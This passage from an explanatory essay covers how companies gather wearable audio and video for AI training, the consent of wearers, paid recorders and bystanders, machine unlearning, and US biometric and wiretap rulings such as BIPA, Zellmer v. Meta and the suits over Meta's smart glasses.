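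The MIT smartwatch study also suggests that little speech may reach a developer. From more than 1,000 hours of recording, Samaradivakara and colleagues got 15,066 utterances averaging 49 words, or about 740,000 words in total, which is some 80 hours of talk at an ordinary pace. If the wearers' utterances were of average length, each wearer contributed about 3,500 words a day, less than a quarter of the 16,000 that Mehl and colleagues measured. Participants had to get other people's consent before each interaction, which may have kept some conversations out. At 3,500 words a day each, a million wearers would need more than eight months to match MiMo-Audio's 100 million hours. After the researchers removed very short turns and joined fragments, 9,901 utterances remained, and many of those were presumably still small talk.

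No one has published a test of always-on audio from adults' wearables as pretraining data for a general model. The closest comparison of recorded talk with written text is *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025). The researchers trained some models on about 5 million words of transcribed American speech to children and others on the same amount of Wikipedia text, then repeated the comparison in French and German. The transcripts gave no consistent advantage in learning grammar. But speech to toddlers differs a lot from what electricians or nurses say to each other at work, and a grammar test would not detect practical knowledge. A more direct experiment would train one copy of a model on everyday transcripts and another on the same amount of podcast transcripts, then compare them on practical questions.

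## Who collects the data now, and have the people in it consented?

An experiment like that needs everyday recordings from people who have agreed to let a model train on them. Companies already gather recordings through the products they sell, through research that owners of those products can join, and by paying people to record. How much the people in the recordings have agreed to varies widely, even among recordings gathered in the same way.

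Consent should be informed, specific, free and revocable, and European data law and medical research ethics largely share these requirements. People give informed consent when they know what the device records, who will see the recording and that a model will train on it. Their consent is specific if they agree to model training itself, rather than to "improving products". It is free if they can refuse without losing a wage, or a feature that would work just as well without the recording. It is revocable if they can withdraw it and the company then stops using the data.

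### Glasses from a shop

Most of the public argument about consumer products concerns Meta. The EFF, an American digital rights group, focuses its smart glasses advice on Meta because similar models, such as Snapchat's, are far less common. The data Meta keeps depends on how the wearer uses the glasses. The table draws on Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*, Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) and Meta's help page about device data.

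| What the glasses capture | What Meta keeps | Use in training or development | What the wearer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos for the wearer's gallery | Nothing, or copies for 30 days if the wearer turns on cloud storage | None for training, according to Meta | Cloud storage is optional |
| Pictures taken to answer a question to Meta AI | The pictures | Contractors label some of them to train Meta's AI | The wearer can turn off "Hey Meta" |
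| Spoken commands and background sound | Recordings and transcripts for up to a year | Training speech software and improving products | The wearer can delete them afterwards, and in the EU can refuse storage |
| Statistics on how people use the glasses | Whatever the wearer agrees to at setup | Developing new products | The wearer can change the choice at any time |

Under these terms, Meta cannot train on most of what wearers film. If every wearer recorded a minute a day for their gallery, the total would be 43 million hours a year, and Meta could not train on any of it. Meta's AI features mostly provide single pictures and spoken commands, which would teach a robot very little about handling objects.

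Wearers get much less warning about the AI features. MacRumors (2025) printed an email in which Meta told customers that the assistant could use the camera unless they turned off "Hey Meta", the phrase that wakes it. In the same email, Meta said customers could no longer stop it from storing their voice recordings. Pictures the assistant takes do not appear in the wearer's gallery. Meta's help page for the assistant suggests asking it to identify a houseplant but does not mention storage, human review or training.

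In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published interviews with workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi that labelled images and videos for Meta. PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026) relays their accounts of seeing people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as legible credit cards. One worker said of the wearers, "I don’t think they know, because if they knew they wouldn’t be recording."

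Some of these pictures were probably accidents. According to UploadVR, the assistant takes a picture when it determines that a question requires one, so a misheard "Hey Meta" can trigger a photo the wearer never meant to take. In the United States and Canada, Live AI, a feature that holds a continuous conversation about what the camera sees, can also capture video clips.

Meta told the BBC that it had paused its work with Sama while it looked into the claims. It added that people review AI content to improve the product, "for which we get clear user consent". The company denies the allegations made in a US lawsuit that draws on the Swedish report.

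There is little evidence of clear consent. According to Business Standard (2026), Meta's terms allow review of people's interactions with its AI "in some cases". A careful reader would learn that a stranger might see a picture, but nobody can consent to a picture they don't know the glasses took. Meta's advertising, by contrast, emphasized privacy. *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the 2023 launch statement that the glasses were "built with privacy at their core".

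Meta's notice on voice recordings is more informative. According to the notice, reviewers listen to some recordings with the pitch altered, and Meta deletes accidental recordings within 90 days of detecting them. But American wearers have no real choice about whether Meta stores their recordings. Voice commands do not require storage, since owners of Meta's first camera glasses, the Ray-Ban Stories, can turn it off and still use them. Wearers in the EU can also refuse storage. Meta asks permission before using statistics on how people operate the glasses for product development, yet it stores American wearers' voice recordings without asking.

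Refusing the AI features is also harder for some people than for others. Engadget points out that Meta promotes the glasses to people who are blind or have low vision. A sighted wearer can read a menu without the assistant, but a blind wearer who declines to share pictures loses the main reason for owning the glasses.

Other companies have set stricter defaults for health data. OpenAI does not train its foundation models on connected health records, and Google trained SensorFM only on data from people who had opted in.

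### Watch owners who opted in

The five million people whose data went into SensorFM agreed that Google could use it, without their names, for research and to develop new health and wellness products and services. Narayanswamy and colleagues used data from the year to September 2025, from participants in more than 100 countries. Participants also gave their age, sex and weight, and the researchers did not link the records to any other data.

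An ethics board also ruled the project exempt as secondary research, meaning research on data collected for another purpose. American rules commonly allow this without new consent when researchers cannot readily tell whose data they hold. An exemption means that the project did not need the full review that a new study on people would get, so it is weak evidence about whether the original consent was good.

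The smaller studies that supplied the health labels went through fuller approval and gave participants something in return. The metabolic study gave people their blood test results free. The sleep study gave a $25 code for Google merchandise to those who attempted at least 12 of the 15 days. The mental health study held a raffle for people who completed enough of the surveys, with an 11.5 per cent chance of winning a $50 gift card, or $5.75 per entrant on average.

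The five million participants gave their consent freely in the most important sense, since a watch counts steps whether or not its owner joins a research programme. Their consent was less specific, because most people would take "health and wellness products" to mean something like a better sleep score, but SensorFM's embeddings also predict whether someone has a job or takes medication for depression. The model can also be used for purposes nobody had thought of when the participants signed up.

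Medical researchers often defend this kind of broad consent by saying that they cannot list every future study, and that asking millions of people again each time would end the research. The argument is reasonable when an independent body decides who may use the data and for what, but weaker when the company that holds the data also decides which products count as health and wellness.

### Recording for money

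In paid capture, people at least do the recording as a task. Paid capture is growing quickly because robot developers want so much first-person video. Nvidia's GR00T 2, a robot model released in November 2026, used more than 400,000 hours of it, according to 易 (2026) in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("10 yuan an hour, she sold herself to robots"), a report for the Chinese business site Huxiu.

In April 2026 the Chinese retailer JD.com announced one of the largest plans, to collect 10 million hours of video in two years from up to 600,000 people. That is ten times as much as DYNA-2 used, and about 17 hours per person if all of them take part. Figure opened its Index app to the public in August. Its founder, Brett Adcock, said in October that people in 112 countries had uploaded 37.5 million clips. That is 625,000 hours if the average clip lasts a minute. Shao reports that Memories.ai aims to collect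 more than 10 million hours by March 2027.

Pay is low and varies with who is hiring. In the table below, the home cook comes from Business Report's *These workers are training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026), and the apron packer is Shoba Kirubakaran, whom NPR interviewed. The Chinese figures come from 易.

| Person recording | Pay |
|---|---|
| Home cook in India with a phone strapped to her head | Just over $2 per hour of video |
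| User of the Chinese app 觅蜂派 | 20 yuan (nearly $3) per accepted hour, up to 45 yuan with daily bonuses, minus equipment rental of 19 to 39 yuan a day |
| Seamstress in a Chinese clothing factory | Her usual wage plus 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour |
| Apron packer in Karur | Her usual wage of $90 a month, about 40 cents an hour |

易 tried the Chinese app by filming half an hour of chores such as wiping tables. The platform accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan. Someone who rents the equipment at full price and earns only the basic rate needs almost two hours of accepted footage a day to cover the rent. At 易's acceptance rate, they would have to film for nearly three hours a day before making a profit.

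Data companies sell this kind of footage for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, but much of the difference between that price and what the people filmed receive goes on equipment, cleaning, labelling and batches that customers reject. Even so, paying the people filmed 10 yuan an hour for all 10 million of JD.com's hours would come to 100 million yuan, about $14 million. Teleoperated robot data costs 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, so developers have a strong reason to put cameras on people who are already at work.

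The people in the data often know the least about how it will be used. The seamstress's factory handed out headsets and told staff to work as usual. Many of her colleagues did not ask where the video went, since it brought in extra money. Kirubakaran learned from NPR's reporter that the camera was there to train robots. According to a summary by GoodElectronics, a network that campaigns on labour conditions in electronics, a Guardian investigation found that factories were paid for the footage, while many workers did not fully understand that technology companies might buy it.

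The Wire reports that a tailor named Ankush Yadav and his friends, who worked at a garment factory on the outskirts of Delhi, suspected that management had not told them the real reason for the cameras. They prised the cameras open, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips that showed their hands and their work and had recorded everything they said.

Workers in these factories cannot easily refuse, because the person asking is their employer. Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, which studies technology's effects on people, called the practice "exploitation of labor" in NPR's report. The seamstress, however, earned more money for the same job. Even with the extra pay, her consent was free only if the factory let staff decline, and the pay did not make it informed.

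A plain explanation matters more to consent than a signed form. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava and Sigamany, 2026) describes representatives of Instawork, an American staffing company, offering to pay shopkeepers and tailors to wear iPhones on headbands. Nobody signed anything, but the representatives explained that the footage would train robots, and several vendors said they had also heard that the robots might one day do their jobs. The vendors own their stalls and could say no, so their consent was better informed and freer than the factory workers'. The lack of a contract still hurt them. Nagraj, a grocer, had been paid for only two of the five days he recorded, and he had no written terms to point to if he wanted his footage back.

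People paid to record footage rarely consent to a specific use of it, because the footage is passed on to others. Memories.ai says that three of the top five AI laboratories buy from it, but it has signed agreements not to name them. According to Dawn, Qanat Consulting Services, which has 2,000 contributors in southern India, is a subcontractor of Objectways and supplies about a dozen larger data firms. Build AI, an American start-up, published its factory recordings, Egocentric-100K, for others to download. A contributor to any of these can agree to "training robots" but cannot know who will use the video or what else they might use it for.

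Consent is clearest when people are paid for recorded conversations. Humyn Labs, a company in Bengaluru, pays people to discuss assigned topics such as politics and entertainment for clients who want examples of speech. Everyone recorded has taken the job, but the conversations are staged, so they lack what everyday audio was supposed to add.

### People who never agreed

Nagraj's camera also recorded his customers handing money across the counter. Meta's voice recordings include background sound, and the pictures its assistant takes include whoever is in front of the wearer. No one asks these bystanders to accept any terms in any of the three routes. Hong (2026) reports in *‘Feeding the beast’* that, according to lawyers suing Meta, even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed has not agreed to AI training. That seems right whatever the courts decide, because people who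 let a friend take their picture normally expect it to stay with the friend.

Meta relies mainly on a light to signal that the camera on its glasses is in use. A white lamp on the front blinks while the wearer takes a photo or records video, and it has no off switch (Meta, 2026). The lamp is 2 mm wide on the second generation of glasses, up from 0.9 mm on the first. If the wearer covers it, the camera stops working. Engadget found companies selling attachments that block the light without disabling the camera, and people offering to drill the lamp out. Meta responded with an update that also disables the camera if the glasses detect physical damage to the lamp. It has rejected a louder shutter sound as impractical.

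Even a working light signals only pictures taken for the gallery or for streaming. Meta explains in *Bystander Privacy* (2025) that the light on its newer glasses stays off when the camera serves AI features. It argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked all the time, and that a wearer translating a menu does not want to keep a picture of the other diners, though Meta itself keeps that picture. The light therefore stays off for many of the pictures Meta trains on, even though it comes on for gallery photos, which Meta says it does not train on.

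The lamp on the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta glasses signals every use of the camera, and the retailer Sunglass Hut tells customers that it stays lit throughout a Live AI session. Meta has not settled how the light should work on its always-on "super-sensing" glasses, according to UploadVR's *Meta Still Internally Debating Privacy Of Always-On AI Glasses*. Even a light that never failed would only notify people that the camera is on. They can walk away, unless they are at work or in a queue, but they still have no way to find out what happens to the picture.

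Asking aloud comes much closer to consent. The 14 people in the MIT smartwatch study had to get permission before each interaction they recorded. That suits a conversation between two people, but a grocer cannot explain robot training to every customer, and a camera that is already running records the people who say no. Wearers would also have to explain what the company does with the recording, and they could not learn that from Meta's help page.

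*People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026) mentions bystanders who joke about singing Disney songs, presumably because a copyright claim might keep the video off social media, but singing would not keep the video out of a training set.

Blurring faces suits robot training well, because the model learns from hands and objects. Meta says it removes "key identifiable information" from pictures for its AI features, but the lawyers suing the company allege that some workers at Sama still saw recognisable faces. Automatic blurring must first find a face, and it can miss one that is half-hidden, badly lit or in a mirror. A stranger who watches someone undress invades that person's privacy even if the face is blurred, and the recording still contains the family's voices, letters and living room.

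Processing recordings on the glasses and then discarding them could protect bystanders better than anything else. If the glasses translated a sign without sending the picture anywhere, a contractor would have nothing to see. Small frames and batteries make this difficult today, and developers would lose most of the data they want. Developers can also use federated learning, in which each device calculates how its own recordings would change the model and sends back only that change. The footage stays with the wearer, but bystanders still contribute to a model without having agreed to it.

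People can request deletion only if they know that a recording exists. Wearers can view and delete their voice recordings in the Meta AI app, after which Meta stops using them to improve its products. Bystanders have no account and usually don't know the wearer's name. To find every picture of a bystander, Meta would have to search its whole collection for that person's face, which would itself be a serious intrusion.

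### Withdrawing from a trained model

Deleting a recording is easy compared with removing its effect on a model that has already trained on it. In the simplest form of training, each step adjusts the parameters by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t; x_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters at step $t$, $x_t$ is the example the model sees at that step, $\nabla\ell$ is the direction of change that would most increase the error on the example, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The update depends on the current parameters as well as the example. If a person's recording changes the parameters at step 1,000, every later step starts from a slightly different place and makes a slightly different adjustment. Subtracting the change made at step 1,000 would leave all the later differences in place.

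Retraining the model without the person is sure to work, but it is too slow to repeat for every withdrawal. A developer can plan ahead by splitting the data into, say, 100 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. One withdrawal then means retraining one model. But each model learns from a hundredth of the data, which costs accuracy, and withdrawals from a large collection arrive constantly. Suppose that 1 per cent of SensorFM's five million participants withdrew over a year. That is 137 people a day, and if their data were scattered at random, the developer would on average have to retrain

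$$100\left(1 - 0.99^{137}\right) \approx 75$$

of the 100 models every day. Waiting and dealing with a month's withdrawals together would mean retraining virtually all of them.

Researchers have also developed approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, which adjust a finished model until it behaves as though it had never been trained on the data. These methods take much less computation than retraining, but it is hard to prove that they remove all of the data's influence.

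One person's ten weeks of records are a tiny part of SensorFM's data, and removing them would probably not change the model's predictions noticeably. A developer could reasonably ask whether removing them is worth the expense. The answer depends on what the person objects to. If they fear that somebody could extract their records from the model, removal matters only if the model has memorised them. If they object to helping build the product at all, the size of their contribution does not matter, and the only honest course is to tell them before they join that they can stop future collection but cannot undo what the model has learned from their data.

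Removing names makes withdrawal harder still, because a company that has destroyed the link between a person and their records can't find the records to delete them. Once footage has gone to a dozen data firms, or anyone can download it, the original collector can't make sure that all the copies are deleted.

### Privacy as the norms of a setting

Consent cannot settle every question about bystanders, because nobody can ask each passer-by, and few people think that every holiday photo with a stranger in it wrongs the stranger. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposes a different test, contextual integrity. On her account, information always moves within a setting, such as a clinic, a shop or a friendship, and each setting has norms about who may share what, about whom, with whom and on what terms. A new practice threatens privacy when it breaks those norms, even if the information was never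 secret.

| | An ordinary sale | The same sale on camera |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information concerns | The customer | The customer |
| Who passes it on | The customer | The shopkeeper |
| Who receives it | The shopkeeper and people nearby | Instawork and whoever trains on the video |
| What it contains | Face, hands, money, shopping | The same, as a film that people can copy and replay |
| On what terms | To complete the sale | To train robots |

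Under Nissenbaum's test, the problem in the shop is that the customer had no reason to expect who would receive the data or on what terms. If privacy meant only secrecy, there would be no problem, because nothing in the shop was hidden. The test also explains why the Sama footage troubles people so much, since almost no setting has stricter norms than a bathroom.

The usual reply is that street cameras, doorbells and phones already film people in public all day. Meta points out that mobile phones have no light to warn the people they film. Kate Lindsay, who co-founded an internet-culture newsletter, raised the worry with the Columbia Journalism Review, asking "what right to privacy do we have in public?" If people already expect cameras everywhere, the norms have changed, and by Nissenbaum's test a few more cameras don't violate them.

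In the second step of Nissenbaum's account, one asks whether a new practice that breaks an old norm serves the purposes of the setting better than the old way did, and whether it treats people fairly. Without that step, any company could make a practice acceptable by doing it until people got used to it. Filming customers does not help anyone buy groceries, though it might lead to robots that benefit people elsewhere. Shop security cameras are a poor comparison because they stay in one place, and their owners generally look at the film only after a theft and soon record over it. People are used to that, but not to strangers on another continent labelling the film.

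A pedestrian who crosses the edge of a frame for two seconds on a crowded street loses almost nothing if the developer blurs faces and discards footage without hands in it, as robot developers have good reason to do. This reasoning fails in homes, workplaces and conversations at arm's length, where wearables add most to what existing cameras record. Those are also the places where developers expect to find the skills and speech that public video lacks.

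## What have US courts decided about biometric and recorded data?

American judges apply narrower tests than Nissenbaum's. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so people who object to a recording usually sue under state biometric data laws or laws against secretly recording conversations. Most rulings so far concern fingerprint clocks, photo tagging and voice assistants. No court appears to have decided yet whether a company may train a model on smart glasses recordings, but these rulings suggest which claims could succeed.

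### What the Illinois Act covers

Most of the biometric cases rely on the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008). At the time, companies were testing fingerprint payments in Illinois grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias. Legislators reasoned that people can change a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint.

The Act protects "biometric identifiers", which it limits to retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Photographs and physical descriptions, such as height or hair colour, don't count. The Act also protects "biometric information", meaning anything a company derives from a listed identifier and uses to identify someone. It doesn't cover other bodily measurements, no matter how well they identify a person.

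Before collecting an identifier, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, for what specific purpose and for how long, and get a written release. Employers may make signing the release a condition of the job, so a worker's consent can satisfy the Act even if it isn't freely given in the ordinary sense. The company must also publish a schedule under which it destroys the data within three years of its last contact with the person.

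The Act bans companies from selling, leasing, trading or otherwise profiting from biometric identifiers, even with people's consent, though its rules on collection and disclosure do make an exception for consent. The ban could affect firms that resell first-person video if they also sell measurements of faces or hands.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) exempts information that a company captures from a patient in a health care setting, or collects for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The limits of this exemption are still unclear. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, revived a suit over an eyewear company's online tool for trying on frames. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*, the judges wanted more evidence on whether the exemption applied.

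People can sue companies under the Act without waiting for a regulator. Someone who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are larger, plus legal fees.

### How the damages grew and then shrank

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had scanned her 14-year-old son's thumb for a season pass without a written release. The park argued that the scan had done him no harm. The Illinois Supreme Court held that he could sue without showing any further injury, because the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act gives people control over their biometric data and the park had taken that control away. Plaintiffs no longer had to show that anyone had stolen or misused the data, so lawyers could bring class actions on behalf of everyone a company had scanned.

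*Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) greatly increased the potential damages in Illinois biometric privacy suits. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain, had to scan her fingerprint to use a company computer. White Castle argued that any claim arose only at the first scan, so she had sued too late. The Illinois Supreme Court decided that a new claim arises with every scan, which White Castle estimated could cost it more than $17 billion. The judges acknowledged the concern about excessive damages and asked the legislature to clarify how courts should calculate them.

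Legislators responded with an amendment that took effect in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now owes that person at most one award. The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to one recipient.

The amendment greatly reduces the damages a person can recover over video. If software scans a face in every frame of a one-minute clip at 30 frames a second, it makes 1,800 scans. At $1,000 a scan, damages would be $1.8 million, but under the amendment the person can recover only $1,000.

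The legislature did not specify whether the limit applied to suits already filed. Federal district judges disagreed, and several state courts decided that it did not, according to Mondaq. In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, Brennan (2026) ruled for the Seventh Circuit on 1 April that it does. Illinois courts apply a new law to pending cases if it changes only the remedy, and the amendment did not change the companies' duties. Reginald Clay, a truck driver who had scanned his fingerprint about 1,500 times, could have sought $7.5 million for those scans but can now seek at most $5,000.

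The question is not fully settled, because a federal court can only predict how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule. No Illinois appellate court had addressed the point when the law firm Thompson Coburn wrote about the decision. By reducing potential awards, *Clay* could push some suits back to state court, where judges are free to disagree with it. Federal courts generally hear disputes under state law only when enough money is at stake, such as $5 million for a large class action.

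Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026) point out in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* that the limit does not expressly cover claims over profiting from biometric data, poor security or a missing deletion policy. Different recipients may also count separately, so if a data firm passed one person's face scan to a dozen buyers, that person might seek a dozen awards, up to $60,000 in all.

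Even when each person is limited to one award, a company with millions of users can face very large claims. Apple is defending a class action over the way its Photos app groups pictures by face. A federal judge let the case advance in June 2026, as Bilyk (2026) reports in *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans*, and the Seventh Circuit then declined to hear Apple's appeal against treating the users as a class. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, puts the possible cost at up to $32.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people. No court has found Apple liable.

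### Faces in training sets

The cases closest to AI training concern Diversity in Faces, a dataset IBM released in 2019 to help researchers make face recognition work equally well for everyone. It combined about a million photographs posted on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, with measurements of each face, such as the distances between features. Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois residents whose pictures were in the dataset, sued Microsoft and Amazon for downloading it.

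In 2021 Judge James Robart, in Seattle, rejected Microsoft's argument that the law's exclusion of photographs ended the case. A photograph is not an identifier under the law, but measurements that software takes from it can be. He dismissed a separate claim that Microsoft had unlawfully profited from the measurements. On his reading, a company breaks the rule against profiting from biometric data when it gives others access to the data in exchange for something of value, for example by selling a product that contains it, but not when it only uses the data to improve a product. A firm that sells a set of face measurements would therefore break the rule, but one that sells a model trained on them probably would not, unless buyers could recover the measurements from the model.

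Robart ended both suits in 2022 because Illinois laws generally apply only to events that take place mainly in Illinois. The plaintiffs lived there and had uploaded their photographs there, but Microsoft and Amazon showed that their staff had downloaded the set elsewhere. Both companies also said they had found it unsuitable for their research. The suits therefore left open whether training on the measurements would have broken the Act.

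Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites without asking the people in them, converted the faces into numerical faceprints and sold police a service that matches a photograph to a name. The American Civil Liberties Union sued, and in 2021 an Illinois judge rejected Clearview's request to dismiss the suit on free-speech grounds. Clearview settled the following year and agreed to stop giving most private companies access to its database. It couldn't afford to settle a separate national class action in cash, so the class received a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million when a judge approved the settlement in 2025.

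The most important ruling for AI developers is *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). Clayton Zellmer never had a Facebook account, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software turned each face into a string of numbers, called a face signature, and compared it with stored templates of users' faces to suggest names. Zellmer had no template. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that his face signatures were not biometric identifiers because nobody could use them to identify him. Facebook kept them for only a fraction of a second and could not turn them back into a face.

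Zellmer lost, but the appeals court held that the Act protects people who do not use Facebook, however inconvenient that is for the company. It rejected the lower court's reasoning that Facebook could not realistically get consent from non-users, which would have left bystanders without protection. Anyone who collects a bystander's identifier therefore needs their written release.

The Ninth Circuit's view of face signatures is open to a serious objection. The Illinois legislature wrote "used to identify an individual" into the definition of biometric information, but its list of biometric identifiers includes a "scan of hand or face geometry" without conditions. Arguably, then, any scan counts, whether or not it can identify someone. The court replied, in effect, that something that cannot identify a person is not an identifier. Its ruling does not bind Illinois state courts.

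### Settlements in Illinois and Texas

None of these companies admitted breaking the law, and a settlement does not decide any legal question. But the size of the settlements shows that companies take the risk of losing seriously.

| Company | Who sued | Amount | Year | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Illinois users | $650 million | 2021 | Suggesting names for faces in photographs |
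| Meta | State of Texas | $1.4 billion | 2024 | The same feature |
| Google | State of Texas | $1.375 billion | 2025 | Face and voice data, location tracking and private browsing |

About 1.6 million people claimed a share of Facebook's Illinois settlement and received roughly $400 each. In November 2021 Facebook turned off its face recognition feature and said it would delete more than a billion face templates.

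Texas law covers a similar list of identifiers, but only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 a violation. The Texas settlements therefore paid nothing directly to the people whose faces Meta and Google had scanned. Google's total also covers matters unrelated to biometrics.

Since January 2026, Texas has let developers use biometric identifiers to build and train AI systems without following the state's consent rules, unless someone uses the system to identify a particular person. If a company captures the data for training and later uses it for another commercial purpose, the ordinary rules apply. A dataset like IBM's would probably be lawful in Texas today for most kinds of training, but the Illinois Act has no such exemption.

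### A bystander in the footage

Suppose a woman wearing camera glasses at a Chicago café asks her AI assistant about the menu. The glasses take a picture that includes another person's face, and the picture ends up in a training set. Whether anyone has collected a biometric identifier depends on what happens to the picture.

| Step | What happens | Is it an identifier in Illinois? |
|---|---|---|
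| Recording | The camera takes and uploads a picture | No, because it is a photograph |
| Labelling | A contractor writes "man in a red coat opens a door" | No, because it is a physical description |
| Blurring | Software locates his face so that it can hide it | Disputed; under *Zellmer*, probably not |
| Training | The model turns parts of the picture into lists of numbers | Probably not, unless the numbers can single him out |
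| Recognition | Software makes a faceprint to match against others | Yes |

Under *Zellmer*, most training on ordinary footage would fall outside the Act. A robot model trained on footage of a person opening a door learns from the hand's movement, and developers don't design its internal representations to tell faces apart. The outcome could change if researchers showed that those representations could be used to identify the person, since the case depended on whether anyone could identify Zellmer. A developer who trained a face-recognition model on the same footage would be in a much weaker position.

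Blurring faces to protect bystanders creates a legal risk, because a company has to find the faces first and may measure them in the process. If courts accept the broader reading of the Act, the safest legal course would be to leave the faces unblurred, which would be worse for the people in the pictures.

Where a company does the scanning would also matter. The man in the café has a better case than Vance did, because the glasses captured him in Illinois, but the company could argue that it did the scanning in a data centre in another state. If the glasses did the scanning themselves and sent nothing on, his obstacle would instead be showing that the company had his data. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by owners of Samsung phones and tablets because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung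 Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*.

The wearer's hands may be a bigger legal problem for robot developers than bystanders' faces. Illinois's list of biometric identifiers includes a "scan of hand geometry," and workers have sued employers over time clocks that measure hands. Locating points on each hand in first-person video is a lot like scanning its geometry. Developers would answer that they use the points to copy movements and do not identify anyone, an argument that won in *Zellmer*. A company filming workers in Illinois could avoid the dispute by getting a written release, but the release would not allow it to sell the hand measurements.

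For voice data, the legal distinction is between a recording and a voiceprint, a set of measurements that distinguishes one speaker from another. Transcribing a spoken order does not require a voiceprint. Software that marks which of several people is speaking comes much closer to creating one, because it has to measure how their voices differ. In a ruling unsealed in June 2026, a California federal judge refused to end an Illinois woman's suit accusing Meta of collecting voiceprints. The parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*.

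The Act's list of identifiers does not include gait or heart signals. Even if a company could recognise someone by their walk or pulse, the Act would not apply, because "biometric information" must also come from a listed identifier. None of SensorFM's 34 measurements would count, so the Illinois law does not cover the largest collection of wearable data behind any published model. Eye-tracking cameras are a closer call because the list includes the pattern of the iris, though not where someone is looking.

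Other states define biometric data more broadly. California's consumer privacy law includes gait patterns and sleep, health or exercise data when they contain identifying information. But Californians can sue under that law only over certain data breaches, and state officials enforce the rest. Washington's 2023 health privacy law also covers gait and lets people sue over more kinds of violations.

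### Who must agree to a recorded conversation

The laws on recording conversations apply whether or not the recording identifies anyone. Under the federal Wiretap Act, a participant may record a conversation without telling the others, as long as the purpose isn't to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Most states follow the same one-party rule, but about a dozen, including California, Florida and Illinois, generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree.

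Both kinds of law protect only talk that people reasonably expect to be private, so shouting across a market stall would not be protected. They also cover only sound, so silent video usually falls outside them. Recording with the same pair of microphone-equipped glasses can therefore have different legal results in different situations.

| Situation | One-party rule | All-party rule |
|---|---|---|
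| The wearer records her own private conversation | Lawful | Unlawful unless the others agree |
| The wearer secretly records a private conversation between two strangers | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| The glasses record a private conversation without her asking | Unlawful, unless accepting the maker's terms counts as her consent | Her acceptance does not cover the others |

Accidental recording is harder to defend than deliberate recording, because perhaps nobody in the room agreed to it. The company's best defence is that it did not intend to record. But in a suit over Google Assistant, a federal judge reasoned in 2020 that a recording can count as intentional if the company knows a fault is causing it and does nothing. That reasoning could apply to any device that listens for a wake phrase, because its maker knows it will sometimes detect the phrase by mistake.

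Two large suits of this kind have ended in settlements. Users accused Apple of letting Siri record them after false activations and letting contractors hear the recordings. Apple agreed to pay $95 million, and users could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices. In January 2026 Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar claims about its assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing. The sums are small for companies of this size, so they may do little to discourage a developer who thinks the recordings are valuable.

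The sums could be much larger if a case went to judgment. A successful plaintiff can seek $10,000 or more under the federal law and $5,000 per violation under California's. Ten million people with one violation each could seek $50 billion under the California law alone. But judges have some discretion over these awards, and a class that large would first have to show that its members' situations were similar enough to decide together.

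### The suits over Meta's glasses

Users began suing Meta within days of the Swedish newspapers' report on Sama. On 4 March 2026 two buyers, Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of Los Angeles, filed a class action in federal court in San Francisco against Meta and Luxottica of America, which sells the glasses. According to MediaLaws' *Designed for Privacy?*, they say they bought the glasses because of Meta's privacy assurances. They allege that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" without making clear that contractors might look at the footage.

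More suits followed that month, and Truth in Advertising's *Meta AI “Smart” Glasses* lists them. Peter Canady's complaint relies on federal and state wiretapping laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Luxottica Again Sued Over AI Smart Glasses Video Sharing* (2026). Steven Beltran and two others also named Sama as a defendant in their *Class Action Complaint* (2026). Bartone's lawyers filed their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 26 March, by which time the number of named plaintiffs had grown from two to 19.

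An amended complaint of 31 August added bystanders, who had never bought or worn the glasses. *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that bystanders had no chance to agree to their faces and voices being "embedded into Meta's AI systems". Hong reports that the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Ryan Clarkson, said many people who did not use the glasses had contacted his firm.

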